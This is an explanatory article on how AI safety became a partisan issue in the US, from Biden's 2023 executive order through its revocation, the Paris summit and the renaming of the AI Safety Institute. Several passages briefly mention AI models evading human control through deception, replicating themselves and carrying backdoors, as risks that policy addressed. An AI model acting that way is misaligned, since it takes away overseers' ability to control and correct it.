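# How AI safety became a partisan issue in the United States after Executive Order 14110

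## What the 2023 executive order did and what "AI safety" meant before it

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told federal agencies how to use and promote artificial intelligence and guard against its risks. Republican and Democratic senators had spent much of that year working together on AI rules. But the Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

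Partisan coding happens when a cause or phrase comes to signal membership of one party, so that people judge it by who supports or uses it. It works largely through party cues, signals from a party's leaders that tell supporters what position to take. Suppose a pollster asks a Republican voter with no firm view whether companies should test powerful AI systems for safety, and the voter says yes. The voter then learns that this was Biden's policy and that Republicans call it dangerous in their platform, and switches to no. The voter has responded to a party cue, since the proposed tests haven't changed.

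In autumn 2023, the public still seemed to judge the order by its content. *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI-safety order* (Defense One, 2024) reported an Ipsos poll from that season in which over 70% of both Democrats and Republicans supported many of the order's measures, such as standards and tests for AI systems. But only 39% of Republicans backed the measures to bring in more highly skilled immigrants, and they were also less supportive of the measures on AI in criminal justice and health care. People reacting only to Biden's name would have had little reason to prefer some measures to others. The poll doesn't show how the same people would have answered after hearing their party's leaders attack the order, because few of those attacks had happened yet.

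### What "AI safety" covered

Before the order, "AI safety" had no settled meaning in Washington. It could mean preventing catastrophic harm, such as biological or cyber attacks carried out with AI's help, or the loss of human control over AI systems. It could also mean preventing bias, such as a hiring or lending program treating applicants differently by race. Others used it for limiting harmful content, such as faked images and disinformation, or for protecting people who depend on a product, such as patients whose hospital uses an AI diagnostic tool. A biologist testing whether a chatbot could help someone make a pathogen and a lawyer challenging a tenant-screening program could both describe their work as AI safety, though they shared almost no methods.

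Biden's order covered all of these. The Federal Register published it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Section 4, on safety and security, takes up about eight of the 36 pages there, and section 7, on equity and civil rights, takes up about three. The rest covers subjects as varied as visas, collective bargaining, patents and robocalls.

The order addressed catastrophic risk most plainly in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered models that were trained on broad data, worked across many contexts and had at least tens of billions of parameters, the numerical values a model acquires in training. A model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it did, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological,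 radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyber attacks, and "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The last example addressed the fear that an AI system might escape human control, which many politicians still treated as science fiction. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards for end users.

One of the order's eight guiding principles covered bias and civil rights, and it tied AI policy to Biden's earlier order on racial equity. Section 4.5 told the Commerce Department to study ways to label and detect AI-made material, and to stop AI from producing child sexual abuse imagery or intimate images of real people without their consent. It set no rules for social media platforms. For the government's own use of generative AI, section 10 called for advice to agencies on safeguards against "discriminatory, misleading,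 inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive outputs," a passage that a reader worried about censorship could point to.

Section 8 protected consumers, patients, passengers and students. Under it, the Department of Health and Human Services was to set up an "AI safety program" to track clinical errors that AI causes in hospitals, including harm to patients "through bias or discrimination". This use of "AI safety" had little to do with pathogens or runaway models.

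The order combined several meanings of safety even in its definition of red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. The definition covered "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as well as unforeseen behaviour and potential misuse. Some critics later blamed this combination for the Republican backlash. However, the duties Biden placed on AI developers were much narrower than the definition.

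### What developers had to report

An executive order normally instructs federal agencies, and a president needs a statute to impose requirements on private companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential dual-use foundation model.

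Companies had to describe their current and planned training of such models and how they protected that work against sophisticated attackers. They had to state who owned and held the model weights (the learned parameters, which are all a thief needs to run the model) and how they guarded them. And they had to hand over the results of their red-team tests. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, those results had to include any tests on four subjects:

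- whether the model lowered the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors
- whether it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- whether it could replicate or spread itself

Discrimination is not on the list. Section 4.2 required companies to report their test results, but it gave the government no power to block a model's release, even if the results were alarming.

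Section 4.2 also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their servers to train large models with potential for malicious cyber activity.

### What the computing threshold meant in 2023

Nobody can tell before training whether a model will be dangerous, so the order used computing power as a stand-in for risk. Until Commerce set better criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

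Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, worked out the price of crossing the main line. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, assumed Nvidia's H100 chip, then the newest, with a peak of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second and 40% of that in real use. The sum then goes as follows:

- 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^14 operations per chip per second, or 2.88 × 10^18 per hour
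- 10^26 ÷ 2.88 × 10^18 ≈ 34.7 million chip-hours
- at $2 per chip-hour, about $69 million

Training runs fail and restart, so Clark added 50 percent to the estimate, which brought it to roughly $104 million. A company with 10,000 of these chips would have needed them for nearly five months. Clark thought very few companies had spent $100 million on a single run.

No well-known model at the time exceeded the order's general threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, or just over a fifth of the threshold. It puts Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released in December 2023, at about half the threshold. Epoch AI rates both of these outside estimates as low in precision, but only a large error would put either model over the threshold. In early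 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likewise found no publicly known model above 10^26, and one that seemed to exceed the order's separate biological threshold. The European Union's AI Act set its own threshold at 10^25, low enough to cover several existing models.

The order therefore applied to the next generation of chatbots rather than those people were using in 2023. Companies had to report a training run while they were still planning it. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The cluster threshold was a peak of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre, about 50,000 H100 chips by Clark's figure. At 40% efficiency, such a cluster could complete a 10^26-operation run in 29 days.

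Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first model in Epoch AI's data with estimated training compute above 10^26 operations (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025). xAI released it in February 2025, after the order had been revoked.

### The testing institute

Section 4.1 gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, 270 days to write guidelines for testing AI systems. The section didn't mention a new body, but two days after the signing, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced one, the US AI Safety Institute. It would carry out the department's duties under the order, particularly evaluating the most advanced models. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, wrote in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (2025) that the institute's purpose was to ensure that leading models did not pose excessive risks to society.

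The Department of Commerce wanted the AI Safety Institute to develop standards for the safety and security of models, and also for authenticating AI-generated content, a subject much closer to the dispute over online speech. Within a year the institute had a staff and, according to the department, a consortium of about 280 members. But Commerce had created it by announcement, not under a law establishing it, so a later administration could rename or redirect it just as easily. That happened in June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

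### The equity and civil-rights sections

Section 7 directed federal agencies to address discrimination. It told the Attorney General to report on the use of AI in sentencing, parole, bail, police surveillance and crime forecasting. It told other departments to publish guidance on automated decisions about public benefits, on hiring by federal contractors and on tenant screening. It "encouraged" regulators of mortgages and consumer finance to have lenders check their underwriting models for bias.

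Unlike the reporting duty, the section imposed nothing directly on the developers of AI models. It called for reports, meetings, guidance and encouragement. Still, Defense One reported that by July 2024 the order had led to a final rule on how nondiscrimination requirements in health programmes apply to AI, and to guidance on the government's own use of AI in settings such as benefits. General readers could also recognise the section's language as Democratic much more easily than a figure like 10^26, because equity was one of the administration's signature words and the section cited Biden's racial equity order by name.

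### Republicans and Democrats in 2023

Biden's order drew on Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed in December 2020, on trustworthy AI in the federal government. It made each agency's new chief AI officer responsible for carrying out duties created by Trump's order. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that Trump's earlier AI orders had aimed at innovation and at removing barriers to AI, and read Biden's use of the Defense Production Act as a turn towards regulation.

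In Congress, work on AI was bipartisan. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, with Josh Hawley of Missouri as its senior Republican. In June, Axios reported in *Scoop* (2023) that Hawley was circulating five principles for a law. They included a right to sue AI companies, a ban on importing AI technology from China, limits on offering AI to children, and licences for anyone creating generative AI models. The Democrats Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, and Martin Heinrich were exploring separate legislation with the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young.

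In July the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed to safeguards meant to make their products safe before release, and some of the commitments provided for outside oversight, according to *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (PBS, 2023). The White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, announced two further steps, an executive order and "bipartisan legislation". President Biden issued the order, but Congress did not pass the legislation.

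In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published the year's most ambitious proposal, a one-page framework for an AI law (available from Blumenthal's office). Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models would have to register with an independent oversight body, which could audit them. To get a licence, they would need programs for risk management, pre-release testing and incident reporting. People could sue over harms, and Section 230, the law that shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post, would not protect AI.

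The framework went much further than Biden's order did a month later. It named GPT-4 as an example of a model that should need a licence, whereas the order's threshold was nearly five times GPT-4's training compute, and developers who crossed it only had to report to the government. The framework also combined several meanings of safety, covering the testing of advanced models, civil rights violations, election interference, export controls against China and protections for children. In 2023, a conservative Republican could put his name to a document that treated discrimination and the testing of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) as parts of one problem.

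Hawley and Blumenthal worked together mostly because they distrusted large technology companies. Hawley told Axios that he feared a repeat of social media, where lobbying had defeated one bill after another. Blumenthal drew the same lesson in *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, where he hoped for legislation by the end of the year and recalled that his nightmare about AI was mass unemployment. Neither was campaigning chiefly about extinction or engineered pandemics, so their alliance is stronger evidence of cross-party support for regulating AI companies than of cross-party concern about catastrophic risk. Hawley's later bills addressed catastrophic risks more directly.

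On 13 September Schumer's group held its first "AI Insight Forum", a closed meeting of senators with Musk, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and others. Senator Young's office advertised the event as bipartisan in *Young, Colleagues Host First "AI Insight Forum" with Tech Leaders* (2023). Jalonick and O'Brien reported in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (2023) that Schumer asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI and said that everyone present raised a hand. The question was so general that agreeing to it committed them to little. According to Roll Call (2023), opinions diverged as soon as the discussion reached licensing and the new agency that Blumenthal and Hawley wanted.

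The dispute over the forums did not follow party lines. Hawley and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, both attacked the forums, and Young called their criticism "unhelpful" and asked whom they would add to the guest list, the Washington Examiner reported in *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*.

### The Republicans who were already sceptical

Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed new AI rules well before the order. In July 2023 he told Fox News that he was against Schumer's effort regardless of its outcome. He thought Congress understood so little about AI that it was more likely to do harm than good, and that strict rules would let China take the lead. He acknowledged that AI posed "real and serious threats" and would need a regulatory framework over the coming decades.

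By September Cruz's tone was sharper. In a written statement released by the Senate Commerce Committee, he complained of "Terminator-style fearmongering" and accused the Biden administration and some colleagues in Congress of using doomsday scenarios to justify federal control. He called guardrails "pseudo-regulations disguised as safety measures". He said other senators had raised concerns about misinformation, discrimination and security, but he doubted that any of these deserved new regulation. He wanted the government to enforce existing law and otherwise largely leave AI alone, as it had done with the internet in the 1990s.

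Cruz's argument was an old one about markets and innovation, and he could have made it against a president of either party. He dismissed catastrophic risk and bias together, weeks before Biden addressed both in the same order. He also told Fox News that Democrats wanted strict rules, although the licensing plan he attacked had Hawley's support.

Free-market groups took the same side when the order appeared. The Washington Times (2023) reported on the day of the signing that technology companies and free-market advocates feared the order would hurt innovation and the American position in the global AI race. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an organisation of conservative state legislators, criticised the order in partisan terms, as part of "a worrisome trend on the Left" away from light regulation of new technology.

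## How Republicans repudiated the order, from the Iowa pledge to the Paris speech

Cruz and the free-market groups objected to AI rules because they feared for innovation. Donald Trump, then running for the Republican nomination, presented his opposition as a defence of free speech when he told a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, on 2 December 2023 that he would cancel the order. Biden had signed it 33 days earlier.

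### The Iowa pledge

Trump made the pledge in one sentence, about fourteen minutes into a speech of more than an hour, according to Roll Call's transcript, *Donald Trump Holds a Campaign Rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa* (2023). Shortly before, he had accused Democrats of wanting to control speech, social media, cars, dishwashers and home heating. He said Biden's homeland security secretary had "admitted" that week that officials were "weaponizing artificial intelligence" against Americans for their political speech. He promised that, once re-elected, he would cancel Biden's AI order and ban the use of AI to censor citizens "on day one".

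The secretary was Alejandro Mayorkas, and the admission is hard to find. The Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI* reported it only as Trump's claim. The closest remark it attributed to Mayorkas was that AI was on the "right path" to addressing its risks, including misinformation. The article also reported that Republicans had objected that federal funding for iVerify, a United Nations-backed programme that helps developing countries identify false claims, breached the First Amendment. People who knew about that dispute could see the AI order as part of it without knowing what the order contained.

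Very little in the order matched Trump's complaint. The closest passages covered a study of labels for AI-made material and advice to agencies about "misleading" or "inflammatory" outputs from their own tools, and Trump cited neither. Cancelling the order would not have stopped a platform or an agency from using AI to moderate posts, so the ban he promised would have needed a separate measure.

Trump had attacked one of the several meanings of "AI safety", the one about limiting harmful content. In that passage he did not mention engineered pathogens, cyber attacks, the testing of frontier models, innovation or China. A Republican who took the party cue would have understood the order to be a censorship measure. The Examiner gave a fuller account, describing an order about job losses, tools for identifying AI-made images and checks on the safety of algorithms. It also reported that some industry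 experts doubted the order would change much without Congress.

### The platform plank

In July 2024 Republicans made the pledge party policy. The Republican National Committee's executive committee voted for the new platform on 8 July, and convention delegates adopted it on 15 July, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. Defense One linked the platform's AI plank to the Iowa rally, but the party's reasons now differed somewhat from Trump's.

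The Republican Party (2024) devoted two sentences to AI, 37 words in all, and promised in the first to repeal "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order". People who worry about AI usually use "dangerous" to describe the systems, but Republicans used it to describe an attempt to oversee them, without explaining what the danger was. Naming Biden let voters who had never heard of the order know whose it was.

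Republicans made two charges against the order in the platform. They said it "hinders AI Innovation", an argument Cruz had been making since the summer of 2023 and one that could be made against almost any regulation. They also said it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology, but did not name the ideas. They probably meant the sections on equity and civil rights, since in the platform's list of headline promises they used "radical" for gender ideology in schools, next to critical race theory. The wording does not exempt the duty to report tests for biological weapons, though it is hard to see how that could count as a left-wing idea.

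In the second sentence, Republicans proposed replacing the order with AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". They kept the free speech theme from the Iowa pledge but dropped the proposed ban on AI censorship. They did not say what "flourishing" would require of an AI company or a federal agency.

The plank's position in the platform suggests that the party saw AI as an economic issue. It is in Chapter Three, on the economy, under the heading "Champion Innovation", between items on cryptocurrency and space. The chapter's first item is a promise to slash regulations. In the cryptocurrency item, as in the AI one, the party accuses Democrats of obstructing a new industry. AI does not appear among the platform's twenty headline promises.

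Republicans did not argue in the plank that AI was harmless or that the government should not test it. A Republican senator who wanted AI tested for biological weapons risks could have endorsed the whole plank, as long as the tests came from an order other than Biden's. The plank made the party's opposition to the order clear but gave only a weak indication of its position on catastrophic risk.

### The revocation and its replacement

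Trump cancelled the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. He did so through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in a single list. The AI order is the 59th item, between an order on Covid-19 vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions over the West Bank.

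Trump opened that document with complaints about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, open borders and "climate extremism". None of his stated reasons concerned AI. His only immediate instruction to every agency head was to stop implementing "unlawful and radical DEI ideology". The same list revoked both of Biden's racial equity orders, including the one that the AI order had cited. Trump was undoing Democratic policies in bulk, and he did not say in the document whether companies should report their red-team results.

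Trump gave reasons specific to AI three days later in Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that AI systems must be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order's one-sentence policy was to keep and extend the United States' "global AI dominance" for the sake of the economy, national security and "human flourishing", a phrase carried over from the platform. The order does not mention free speech or include the ban on AI censorship that Trump had promised in Iowa. It does not use the word "safety", and it uses "safe" only when citing the title of Biden's order.

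The instructions to officials were less sweeping than that language. Trump told his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. They had to identify any action that was inconsistent with the dominance policy or stood in its way. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions as appropriate, and everything else could stay.

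The review therefore favoured some parts of Biden's programme over others. A reviewer could justify keeping guidance on testing whether a model could help with cyber attacks as serving national security, which Trump had named as a purpose of the policy. Guidance on checking lending models for racial bias had no such protection, and an official might well have counted it as an engineered social agenda.

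Trump also gave his budget office 60 days to revise two Biden-era memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI (M-24-10 and M-24-18). The office was to make them consistent with the new policy rather than withdraw them. He asked the three advisers for an AI action plan within 180 days.

Trump later described these events slightly differently. In his December 2025 order on state AI laws, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he attributed the revocation to the order of 23 January. He also called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry", though the main thing Biden's order required of developers was reporting.

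### The Paris speech

Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy abroad on 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India hosted the summit, which Deseret News (2025) described as the third major international meeting centred on AI. Vance spoke for fifteen and a half minutes. The word "safety" occurs five times in the full transcript, Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), and Vance never mentions Biden or the 2023 order.

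Vance said in his opening remarks that he had not come to talk about AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple ...", but about AI opportunity. He was referring to the AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. He thought that people at such gatherings were often too self-conscious and too risk-averse. He did not discuss anything that governments had agreed at the previous meetings.

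Vance then made four points. He said American AI would remain the world's gold standard and the United States would be the partner of choice for other countries. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He said AI had to stay free from ideological bias, and that American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship". Finally, he said the administration would keep AI on a "pro-worker growth path".

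Most of Vance's detailed complaints about regulation concerned Europe. He attacked the European Union's Digital Services Act for its rules on taking down content, and its data protection law, the GDPR, for the legal costs it put on small firms. He said some firms had blocked European users as a result. But he supported protecting children online, arguing that stopping a predator from reaching a child was quite different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion that the government considered misinformation. Advocates of both kinds of restriction used the language of safety.

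He also rejected the fear of mass unemployment that Blumenthal had raised in 2023. Vance said AI would make people more productive and would "never replace human beings". He said too many AI industry leaders missed the point when they talked about replacing workers.

Vance's second use of "safety" belittles it most plainly. He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. The remark came in a passage about energy, after he complained that friendly countries were losing their industry and driving reliable power off their grids. He did not say whose hand-wringing he meant, or about which risk.

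The third and fourth uses come in Vance's remarks on incumbents, the large companies that already dominate the market. He said that those demanding regulation most aggressively were very often the companies that already had the advantage. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, he said, political leaders "ought to ask" whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. He named no company. In principle, a safety rule could still pass his test. Cruz had doubted that the risks justified new rules, whereas Vance questioned the motives of the people asking for them. Hawley distrusted the same large companies, but in 2023 he had concluded that the government should license them.

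Vance then turned to the "social agendas" that he said governments, businesses and nonprofits had advanced through AI. His examples were image generators that had depicted George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. The systems he mocked had nothing to do with tests for dangerous capabilities. But listeners who heard about self-interested safety regulation and politically slanted pictures within the same minute could easily have taken them for one problem, and this kind of association can make an issue partisan.

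The fifth use is a concession near the end of the speech, where Vance said his argument did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", but that "focus matters". The concern he kept was, in substance, about adversaries. He said authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their militaries and surveillance. The administration, he said, would block such efforts, protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and close off ways for adversaries to obtain AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people".

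Vance ended the speech by describing a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, which he had held on a visit the day before. He compared AI to such weapons, which he said were dangerous in the wrong hands but tools for liberty and prosperity in the right ones. The comparison covers catastrophic risk from misuse, such as a hostile government running a stolen model. It does not cover the risk that a system escapes the control of a well-meaning owner, since a sword cannot act on its own, and Vance did not mention that risk.

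The United States did not sign the summit's final statement. Deseret News, citing Reuters, reported that Vance refused to. He did not mention the statement in his speech. The closest he came to giving a reason was calling for international rules that foster AI and do not "strangle" it. The refusal fits his complaints about European regulation, but it is weak evidence of what the administration thought about catastrophic risk.

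### From Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute, the government's AI testing body, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the renamed body as "pro-innovation, pro-science" and used the word "safety" only in the old name.

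Lutnick's explanation echoed the Iowa pledge. For far too long, he said, "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and innovators would no longer be limited by these standards. This charge is hard to match to anything the institute did. Biden's order gave it no power to stop the release of a model, and companies did not have to follow its guidelines. In his next sentence, Lutnick promised that CAISI would keep AI systems secure by the administration's own national security standards.

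CAISI stayed inside NIST, and the department gave it much of the institute's earlier work. It would write guidelines and best practices for the security of AI systems, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

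Biden had also made companies report tests on biological weapons and software flaws, but two other subjects from his order are missing from CAISI's list. These are a model's ability to influence events through software or tools and its ability to replicate itself. Tests of these abilities were the closest to the fear of losing control of an AI system. CAISI could still study them, because "such as" introduces its list, but the word "demonstrable" favours risks that a laboratory can already measure. Like Vance in Paris, the department associated the threat with foreign adversaries, mentioning "covert, malicious behavior" as something to look for in their AI systems.

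Other tasks gave CAISI a more competitive role. It would compare American and adversary AI systems, track the spread of foreign AI, look for backdoors in foreign models, and represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The list left out discrimination and the authentication of AI-generated content, both of which the Commerce Department had assigned to the institute in 2023.

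Some advocates of AI safeguards were relieved. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie quoted Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy nonprofit. Carson called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties, but said lawmakers still had to give CAISI enough resources and authority. His group wanted the testing to last, so it had a motive to congratulate a Republican administration on preserving it. It also traced NIST's work on evaluating advanced AI back to Trump's first term, which made the work easier for Republicans to claim as their own. Still, the task list supports Carson's claim of continuity on testing for weapons and cyber attacks.

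### Safety research in the AI Action Plan

The plan that Trump had requested in January came out in July 2025 as *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Several of its measures would have fit in the 2023 order. One section proposed an "evaluations ecosystem", as IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* reported. It recommended guidelines for agencies on evaluating their own AI systems and new meetings of the consortium that NIST had assembled to work on measurement. The plan also called for work on the national security risks of frontier models. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary in a database of AI policy documents, also lists biosecurity measures and safeguards against deepfakes.

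The plan also had a section on "interpretability, control, and robustness". Interpretability is the study of how a model arrives at its outputs by looking inside it. Control means keeping a system within set limits even when it does not behave as its makers intended, and robustness means that it keeps working when given inputs designed to make it fail. The plan assigned a research programme on all three to DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, which would work with CAISI and the National Science Foundation.

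This measure comes closest to addressing the loss of human control, a risk missing from the Paris speech and from CAISI's list. Research on control is useful against a misbehaving model whoever owns it, and people who fear a loss of control have long asked for it. The White House need not have shared their fear, because the same programme also serves a military research agency that has its own reasons to want systems that behave predictably.

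*Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, published by Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, placed this research "at the heart" of the plan. That overstates its prominence, since the section comes after others on AI adoption, workers, manufacturing and scientific data. The group was more convincing when it described many of the plan's provisions as part of an emerging consensus between the parties. It identified two provisions that might break the consensus, neither of them about catastrophic risk. One would restrict funding for states with "onerous" AI regulations, which could alienate Republicans who value state autonomy. The other would have federal agencies buy only "objective" language models, which could alienate Democrats who worry about misinformation and bias.

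### What changed besides the words

The table compares what the government did about AI risk under Biden with what replaced it by the end of July 2025.

| Function | Under Biden | Under Trump, by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on the largest training runs | Mandatory for developers above the computing threshold | None |
| Results of safety tests | Mandatory reports to the government | Voluntary agreements with CAISI |
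| Testing body | US AI Safety Institute, within NIST | CAISI, within NIST |
| Biological and cyber risks | Two of the four subjects for test reports | CAISI evaluations; biosecurity measures in the Action Plan |
| Loss of human control | Part of the definition of a dual-use model; test reports on self-replication | Not on CAISI's task list; research on interpretability and control in the Action Plan |
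| Bias | Reports and guidance on discrimination | Purchases of "objective" language models only |
| Agencies' own use of AI | Two budget office memoranda | Orders to revise both memoranda |
| AI-made fakes | Study of labels and detection | Safeguards against deepfakes |

Trump reversed Biden's policy on bias, although both presidents used the word. Biden wanted agencies to find out whether automated systems treated tenants or job applicants worse because of race. Trump wanted systems without "ideological bias", and Vance's examples of it were pictures that added black people and women to scenes from American history. A company that adjusted a model to please Biden's administration could have displeased Trump's.

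The largest practical loss was mandatory reporting. Biden had required companies above the threshold to report their test results, even alarming ones. Under a voluntary agreement, the government learns only what a company is willing to share, and it may learn nothing about a company that declines to sign. AGORA classifies the Action Plan as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector. The closest provision to a disclosure duty that IAPP found in the plan would require federally funded researchers to disclose certain datasets used in their experiments.

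The loss was greater because Trump ended the duty only weeks before xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates was the first model to cross the threshold.

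## The view that the order itself made safety partisan

Some observers blame Biden for the split because they think he turned a concern that both parties shared into one president's programme. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has made this case repeatedly since the order appeared.

When Republicans promised in July 2024 to repeal the order, Thierer called the promise an unsurprising response. He said in R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order* that Biden's move "quickly politicized this issue and derailed the bipartisan momentum for legislative action". He thought the White House should have worked with Congress first. After Trump revoked the order, he wrote in *Trump’s New AI Executive Order Begins Undoing Biden’s Bureaucratic Mess* that Biden had "pushed too far, too fast".

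Thierer opposes most new AI regulation, so he would have disliked much of the order whoever signed it. But in February 2024 he praised its steps on skilled immigration, and in testimony to a House subcommittee that March he called some provisions "more reasonable". He wanted Congress to pass a law that relied on existing agencies, displaced state AI rules and let companies build without asking permission.

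Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. In 2023 Democrats and Republicans were moving together towards AI legislation.
2. Biden went around Congress with a sweeping order, and Republicans objected to that.
3. Their objection spread from the order to AI safety as a cause, and bipartisan lawmaking stopped.
4. If Biden had worked through Congress, the cause would have stayed bipartisan.

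### Whether Congress was close to a law

At least two Republican senators were working with Democrats on a catastrophic risk months before the order. Schumer and his three partners, Heinrich, Young and Rounds, agreed in May 2023 that any plan had to be bipartisan, New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) reported. They then met almost weekly, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*, and hoped to guard against threats including biological weapons.

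They had no bill, however. Schumer had said in June that new rules would take "months", not years, but when Congress left at the end of 2023 lawmakers had not moved any of the proposals, The Hill reported. Only the last two months of that period came after the order. On the day Biden signed it, Thierer wrote in *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage* that Congress "continues to struggle" with AI and that comprehensive legislation "appears unlikely in the near term". That is hard to reconcile with his later claim that momentum had been growing until the order stopped it.

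Cooperation also continued afterwards. In January 2024 Young said the Senate would produce several smaller AI bills instead of one large one. According to The Washington Times (2024), he attributed the change to the number of good proposals members had already written, and did not blame Biden. In February House leaders appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, which Thierer welcomed as "a sensible step forward". Axios's *Bipartisan Senate group releases sweeping AI report* (2024) reported that Schumer's group published its roadmap for legislation in May. Schumer told the Senate that two of its committees were amending and voting on AI bills in July. The House task force finished in December with 85 recommendations, and its 24 members co-sponsored all of them.

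Congress still did not pass a broad AI law, but Thierer himself pointed to an older cause in *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025). Both parties had wanted a national privacy law for years but could not agree on whether it should displace state laws and who could sue. He expected the same disputes to hold up AI legislation, and they would have done so even if Biden had never signed the order.

Two Democrats who took part remember the partisan split coming later. In NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, published in June 2026, Representative Don Beyer of Virginia recalled "a real bipartisan push to do something" in 2024. Representative Seth Magaziner of Rhode Island said that Trump's hands-off approach at the start of his second term "really set things back in Congress". Both had a partisan reason to blame Trump, but the task force's report supports Beyer's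 memory.

### The defenders' reply

Supporters of the order used the same record to justify it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explained in *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* that Biden had relied on executive powers because Congress could not agree on legislation. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution told a Republican-led House subcommittee in March 2024 that the dispute over the president's powers would go away if Congress set the limits itself. Thierer responded in a note to his testimony at the same hearing that another president could undo an order "with the stroke of a pen", as Trump did ten months later.

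The defenders also said that the reporting rules were a national-security measure. Ami Fields-Meyer, who worked on the order in the White House, told TIME in July 2024 that if Trump's campaign thought "rigorous national security safeguards" were radical liberal ideas, every American should worry. The rules fit that description, since they focused on weapons, cyber attacks and self-replicating models. But this argument did not win over Republicans who doubted the rules' legal basis or feared what the government would do with the information.

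### What Republicans objected to

Most of the early criticism from lawmakers and free-market groups was about the reporting rules and Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to impose them. On 14 November 2023 a foundation linked to Americans for Prosperity (2024), a conservative advocacy group, requested government records on why Biden had invoked emergency powers. It sued in January 2024, saying AI was "a reality, not an emergency". Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden’s use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reports that in December 2023 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, complained that Biden had used the law on AI developers but not to speed up permits for chip factories.

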